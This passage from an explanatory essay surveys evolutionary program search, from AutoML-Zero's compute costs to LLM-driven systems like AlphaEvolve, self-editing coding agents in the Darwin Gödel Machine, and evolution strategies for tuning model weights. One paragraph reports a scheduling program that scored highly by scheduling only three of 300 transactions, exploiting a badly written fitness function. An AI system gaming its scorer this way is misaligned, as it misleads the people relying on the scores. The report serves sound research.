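| Multiplying inputs together, so that they interact | 1.46 points |
| Scaling each gradient to the same length | 1.20 points |
| Adding random noise to the input | 0.16 points |

In further experiments, the search began with the evolved two-layer network instead of empty programs. When training data was scarce, 8 of 30 runs added noise inside the network, a known remedy for too few examples, and none of 30 control runs did. When training had to be short, all 30 runs evolved a learning rate that shrank over time, compared with 3 of 30 controls. Evolution can therefore adapt an algorithm to its training conditions, but these results are little evidence about a search that starts from empty programs.

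### Computing and search design

Each main experiment ran on 10,000 processor cores for five days, or about 137 core-years. *AutoML-Zero* does not give the number of programs tested, but its other figures allow an estimate. In a simpler set of runs, each core performed 100 billion training steps in about 12 hours. At that rate, a main experiment would perform 10^16 steps. Fully testing one program took between 800 and 80,000 steps, so the total would be between 10^11 and 10^13 programs. The reported speeds of 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second per core imply 10^13 or slightly more, but that count includes skipped duplicates and poor programs abandoned early.

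If each core performed 10^10 FLOP/s, the experiment used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. The K computer could have done that much computation in a little over an hour. Cotra's estimate for natural evolution is more than 21 orders of magnitude larger than the experiment's total.

Real and colleagues also measured how the amount of computing and the design of the search affected the results. They repeated a simplified version of the task with different numbers of processes, adding one improvement at a time. The table shows how often a run produced an algorithm that beat the two-layer network.

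| Search method | 10 processes | 100 processes | 1,000 processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Also exchanges programs between populations | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Also skips programs that behave identically | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Also uses handwritten digits for half the populations | 0% | 2% | 27% |
| Also abandons poor programs early | 0% | 10% | 53% |

The search needed both a better design and enough computing power, since the basic method failed even with 1,000 processes and the full method failed with ten. Including digits helped even though the final test used photographs, much as related goals helped in Kashtan and Alon's circuits, but a search that used only digits never succeeded. Crossover, which Koza relied on, did not help in early trials.

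### What the designers supplied

The population began with empty programs, but the designers built a lot of structure into the system around them. They separated prediction from learning, presented the examples one by one, and gave the correct answer to *Learn* but not to *Predict*. They also supplied vectors and matrices of the right size for the data, and a measure of error. Evolution from random symbols would first have to produce organisms that benefit from making predictions and correcting them.

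The same structure limited what the search could find. Programs had no loops or subroutines of their own, so each layer of a network had to evolve separately. They also could not represent convolutions, which apply the same small calculation across a whole image and were standard in good image recognition systems. *AutoML-Zero* acknowledges both limits.

After the search, researchers also had to find and replace some lines of the evolved programs by hand. These lines calculated a setting from an unrelated quantity that happened to have the right value on the small tasks. On larger images, the value was no longer right, and accuracy could drop sharply.

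This makes AutoML-Zero a borderline case under Yampolskiy's definition, which does not specify how much the programmer knows. A programmer who knows backpropagation could write the 14-instruction network in much less than an hour, while one who had to invent backpropagation from high-school mathematics would probably need far longer. The main search was closer to working from scratch, but its best algorithm had fewer than 20 useful instructions and needed human tuning. AutoML-Zero is an advance on earlier evolved programs, but not a clear counterexample to Yampolskiy's finding.

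John Co-Reyes and colleagues reported in 2021 that a search from basic operations had rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a standard method in which a program learns from the difference between successive predictions of reward. But their best new algorithms came from a search that began with an existing algorithm. In 2023, Stephen Kelly and colleagues extended AutoML-Zero to robot control and evolved programs that kept a simulated four-legged robot from falling when one of its legs suddenly failed. These programs controlled particular bodies, and they do not clearly overturn Yampolskiy's finding either.

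Also in 2023, Xiangning Chen and colleagues at Google used evolutionary search to find Lion, a rule for training large neural networks. They started from AdamW, a human-written rule. Since then, the best-known program searches have used language models to propose changes, which gives the search far more starting structure.

### Cost and program length

Friedberg's machine needed several hundred thousand attempts to find a program for one logic operation, while AutoML-Zero tested between 10^11 and 10^13 programs to find an algorithm of fewer than 20 instructions. These tasks are too different to give a reliable estimate of how fast search effort grows with task difficulty. Within AutoML-Zero, as tasks got harder, working programs became rare much faster than the effort needed to find them increased, because the search could build on partial solutions.

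Whether that would continue is crucial for anything as complex as a mind. An instruction in the main experiments takes at most about 17 bits to specify, so the best algorithm holds fewer than 350 bits. Baum estimated that the program in human DNA holds 80 million bits, at least 230,000 times as many. If the search compute per bit stayed the same, finding a program of that length would take about 10^25 FLOP, less than the largest training runs already use. If the compute for each test also grew in proportion to the program's length, the total would be about 10^30 FLOP, or 32 years at 10^21 FLOP/s.

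But if each additional 350 bits only doubled the compute required, the total would have tens of thousands of digits. We can't tell from AutoML-Zero which of these cases is right, because its programs had at most 87 instructions. Testing a mind would also take much longer than testing an image classifier, even if the search found a useful improvement at every step.

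## Evolutionary search that starts from human code and trained models

Some newer systems use seeded search, evolutionary search that begins from human-written code or a trained model. They improve programs hundreds of lines long after testing only thousands of candidates, far fewer than AutoML-Zero tested to find its short algorithms.

### Language models as a source of mutations

A language model is trained to predict the next piece of text on an enormous amount of human writing, which often includes computer code. In seeded search, the system gives the model some good programs and prompts it to write a better one. An automatic scorer tests the result, and the best programs become the parents of later ones. The model replaces random mutation, while selection works much as it does in ordinary evolutionary search.

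Hemberg, Moskal and O'Reilly (2024), in *Evolving Code with A Large Language Model*, point out that this makes the mutations depend on abilities the model acquired in training. Suppose an improvement needs five specific new instructions. If each takes 17 bits to specify, as in AutoML-Zero, random mutation would produce all five together about once in 4 × 10^25 attempts. A language model that gives each correct instruction a 10 percent chance would write all five about once in 100,000 attempts. A good source of mutations can therefore greatly reduce the difficulty of making many changes at once, which dominated Raj's estimate.

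Lehman, Jain and colleagues were among the first to use language models this way, in *Evolution through Large Models* (2022). According to *GAVEL* (2024), their model was trained on changes that programmers had saved on the code-sharing site GitHub, along with the programmers' descriptions of them, so it could propose edits like those a person would make. The search produced hundreds of thousands of working Python programs that build simulated walking robots, a kind of program absent from the model's training data. Lehman and colleagues then used these programs to train a second model, which could design a walker to suit a given terrain. The search had created training data where none existed, though the first model had already learned Python from human examples.

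In 2023, Google DeepMind's FunSearch applied the idea to mathematics. Google DeepMind (2025) describes this as the first demonstration that language models can write functions that help discover new, provably correct results on an open scientific problem. Its successor is AlphaEvolve, and Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, compare the two systems:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
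| Code that evolves | one function of up to 10 to 20 lines | a whole file of up to hundreds of lines |
| Proposals from the language model | millions | thousands |
| Longest evaluation | 20 minutes on one processor | hours, on many chips at once |
| Effect of a stronger language model | no benefit | better results |

The roughly thousandfold drop in proposals is not a controlled measurement, because the systems worked on different problems and AlphaEvolve also gives its models more information about each problem.

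### How AlphaEvolve works

1. An engineer supplies a complete program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores the results.
2. The system draws a parent and several other programs from its database and puts them in a prompt, usually with their scores.
3. A language model proposes edits to the parent. One model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, makes many quick proposals, and a stronger one, Gemini 2.0 Pro, makes fewer but better ones.
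4. The system runs the edited program, starting with easy tests so that it can drop bad candidates early.
5. It adds the scored program to the database, which preserves variety as well as high scores, and returns to step 2.

The best-known result is AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying two 4 × 4 grids of numbers, which works for complex numbers and multiplies pairs of numbers 48 times. The ordinary method needs 64 of these multiplications, and a method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work needs 49. Other methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but they can't be applied repeatedly to multiply larger grids, where the savings add up.

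AlphaEvolve started from a standard, human-designed program that used gradient descent to look for multiplication methods. Over 15 mutations, it changed the program's optimiser, starting values and measure of error, and the improved program then found the new method.

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer for about 75 percent of them and found a better one for about 20 percent. At Google, it found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources. It also made a calculation used in training Gemini 23 percent faster, which shortened Gemini's overall training time by 1 percent.

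They then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. In the version without evolution, the language model received the same starting program every time, so it could not build on earlier proposals. With the same amount of computing, this version did worse on both tasks they tried, matrix multiplication and a sphere-packing problem. Using only a small language model also worsened the results on matrix multiplication, the only task on which they tested that change. This evidence comes from only two tasks, with three runs per setting.

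People supplied more than the starting code. Mathematicians suggested most of the open problems that led to discoveries and advised on how to pose them. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* says the input code should already work correctly. The search therefore doesn't have to find the first working program, which was the hardest part for Friedberg's machine.

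### An agent that edits its own code

AlphaEvolve's search procedure stays largely fixed while the programs it evolves improve. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had earlier proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite any part of itself after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with tests.

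Their system evolves coding agents, programs that let a language model read, edit and run code. The starting agent has one tool for running commands and another for viewing and rewriting whole files. In each iteration, a second language model examines a parent agent's failures and suggests an improvement, which the parent then makes to its own code. The new agent joins an archive if it can still edit code.

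Any agent in the archive without a perfect score can become a parent. Its weight in the draw is

1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where a is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solves half the tasks has a weight of 0.5 before it has any such children and 0.125 after three. One that solves 20 percent and has none has a weight of about 0.05, so weak agents still get an occasional chance.

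Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 iterations, each producing one new agent. They used two sets of programming tasks: SWE-bench, which contains real problems reported in software projects, and Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. They also tested three restricted versions of the system.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
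| Always uses the best agent as the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive helped because useful changes did not always raise the score immediately. On SWE-bench, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents. In Avida, too, a harmful mutation had been a step towards the hardest function.

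Self-editing appears to have helped as well, but the runs that used it cost more. A full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for a run in which the starting agent made all the edits. Zhang and colleagues reply that the cheaper run's gains tapered off quickly, so more money might not have closed the gap.

Some of the measured gain was probably luck, because the system picked the best agent by its score on a limited set of tasks. The best Polyglot agent solved 38.0 percent of the 50 tasks used in the search but only 30.7 percent of the full benchmark. The starting agent solved about 14 percent of each set.

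The evolved agents could view part of a file, replace selected text, and make several attempts at a task before choosing the best. These improvements carried over unevenly to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the one used in the search, the score on SWE-bench rose from 19.0 to 59.5 percent, but on Polyglot it rose only from 35.6 to 36.8 percent. The search never changed the language model, so it only found better ways to use abilities the model already had.

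Researchers have since let more of the process evolve. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, and Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while it works. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, a 2026 system that can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself and has shown gains in several domains. Hyperagents is a step towards Hannun's meta-evolutionary algorithms, but it still starts with a trained model.

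### Evolving the weights of a trained model

Seeded search can also change a language model's weights directly. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used evolution strategies to tune models with billions of weights, with only 30 altered copies per step. Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target, such as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 to make 950.

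They compared this with reinforcement learning, the usual method for such tuning. For five of their seven models, the table shows the share of puzzles each model solved, alongside its best result with reinforcement learning.

| Model | Before tuning | Reinforcement learning | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
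| Qwen, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| LLaMA, 1 billion | 0.4% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| LLaMA, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Evolution strategies did best on all seven models, even though Qiu and colleagues adjusted the reinforcement learning settings for each model and used the same evolution settings for all of them. The results come from one kind of puzzle, so they are narrow evidence for a general advantage, but they show that the method can tune very large models.

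It is surprising that 30 copies were enough, because the formula for the error of evolution strategies implies that if all 3 billion weights mattered equally, an estimate from 30 copies would have an error about 10,000 times as large as the gradient. Thirty copies were probably enough because training had left the model in a region where relatively few directions affect the score. By contrast, Sarkar and colleagues used about a million copies to train even a small language model from random weights. The tasks were too different to measure how much starting from a trained model reduced the number of copies needed, but population sizes that work for tuning are a poor guide to those needed for training from scratch.

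Changing a trained model's weights may not be the best way to use it either. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) found that sampling many programs from an unchanged model worked better than randomly altering its weights. A simple method that kept the model fixed and changed only the current program worked better than both.

### Evolution against repeated sampling

If a language model can already write a good solution, asking it many times and keeping the best answer may work as well as evolution. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested this on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve study. Because AlphaEvolve's code isn't public, they compared repeated sampling with ShinkaEvolve, a similar open system. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem and used models from the same family.

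Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems. A second simple method, which showed the model randomly chosen earlier programs that had run successfully, did so on six. This method built on earlier work but had almost no selection, because it didn't favour programs with high scores. Both comparisons use a single ShinkaEvolve run per problem.

How a problem was set up mattered more than the search method. For one mathematical inequality, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve and all three methods improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to let the programs search a larger class of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482. Expert advice in the prompt also helped. On a circle-packing problem, ShinkaEvolve reached its best published result in all three runs with its usual advice, but in only one of three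 with minimal advice.

Gideoni and colleagues did not test whether selection would help more with a much larger budget. On the sphere-packing problem, the best of their three methods placed 438 spheres, while AlphaEvolve had placed 593, probably with more computing and expert knowledge. They think their conclusion also holds for larger budgets, and cite a 2026 study in which a very simple system competed with AlphaEvolve at finding mathematical proofs, in experiments that cost hundreds of dollars each.

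Later studies show that the comparison between evolution and repeated prompting depends on whether we count proposals or tokens. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) evolved programs that control mobile networks, with 64 proposals per run. Evolution kept improving throughout the run, whether or not it started from existing programs, while repeated prompting gained little after the first few proposals. But each proposal in an evolutionary search can use many more tokens, because the prompt contains earlier programs.

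*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) corrects for this by counting tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. It reanalysed 600 runs of three evolutionary methods on five tasks. Given equal tokens, independent sampling could make about six times as many attempts as evolution, and evolution's advantage was 5 percent or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of method and task.

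Even the ranking of evolutionary methods changes with the budget. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) varied both the number of separate searches and the length of each. On one task, the method that was worst with a single search was best with forty. Papers on newer systems, such as *CodeEvolve* (2025) and *TurboEvolve* (2026), report better results than other methods at matched budgets, but outperforming another evolutionary system does not show that evolution was necessary.

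High scores can also mislead. In the study that counted tokens, the best program for scheduling 300 transactions scored five times the baseline by scheduling only three of them, and the scorer accepted it. A language model makes it easier to find both good programs and programs that exploit a badly written fitness function.

Together, these tests suggest that selection often adds a modest gain when a capable model proposes the changes. They provide little evidence about selection when mutations are random, as in AutoML-Zero, where evolution succeeded on tasks where random search failed.

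### How much of the work was done in training

The proposals take much less computation than training the model that makes them. Suppose a model with 10^11 weights makes 10,000 proposals and uses 20,000 tokens for each. At two operations per weight per token, the proposals take 4 × 10^19 FLOP, about the same as a main AutoML-Zero experiment. GPT-4's estimated training computation was about 500,000 times larger, so counting only the search would leave out almost all the computation.

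Adding the training computation would still not be enough, because the human text drew on centuries of mathematics and decades of programming. A search from a minimal start would not have that text, and more training could not replace it.

An engineer planning another AlphaEvolve project can reasonably use its figure of a few thousand proposals and ignore the model's training, since the model doesn't have to be trained again. Because the figure excludes that training, it can't be used to estimate how long evolution would take to produce a comparable source of mutations on its own.

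Some experiments indicate how much the prior knowledge contributes. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) gave a language model 48 numerical problems in which it could learn about an unknown function only by testing points. With 100 tests per problem, the model did better than CMA-ES, a classical evolution strategy, on 9 problems and worse on 39. The model searched poorly on these problems, where familiarity with human code is little help.

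*ELMER* (2026) compared a language model trained to describe program changes in words with conventional random changes to a program's structure. The language model searched more efficiently for the same number of evaluations. Its programs also scored higher on new data, averaging 0.45 against 0.35, though the study presents this second result as descriptive and not as a confirmed difference.

### Does natural evolution have a head start too?

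Natural evolution also builds on earlier results, so it can seem unfair to discount seeded search for starting with a trained model. The mutations that led from apes to humans changed a genome that already contained working instructions for bodies and brains, including genes such as *ey*. Zhang and colleagues similarly compare their method to science, where each advance depends on many earlier ones. Their archive keeps imperfect agents because these may lead to better ones.

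This is a good argument for calling AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine evolutionary searches, but it doesn't make them evidence about searches from a minimal start. Natural evolution accumulated its genes through the same process that later used them, so its total time includes the time that took, whereas the knowledge in a language model came from outside the search.

Researchers would have to show that a search can build up equivalent knowledge by itself before using seeded search as evidence for a minimal start. They could begin with random programs, train the model that proposes mutations only on programs the search has found, and see whether progress speeds up as the model improves. Lehman and colleagues' walking robots are a partial example. The search created the data for the second model, but the first model had learned from human code.

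The claim that human knowledge is indispensable also needs more evidence. Researchers could train a series of models on less and less human text, then run the same search with each. If the results fell to the level of random mutation, human text must have supplied the advantage. But a search might still acquire comparable knowledge in another way, such as from a simulated world. Ruling that out in practice would require showing that it takes more computing than anyone could obtain.
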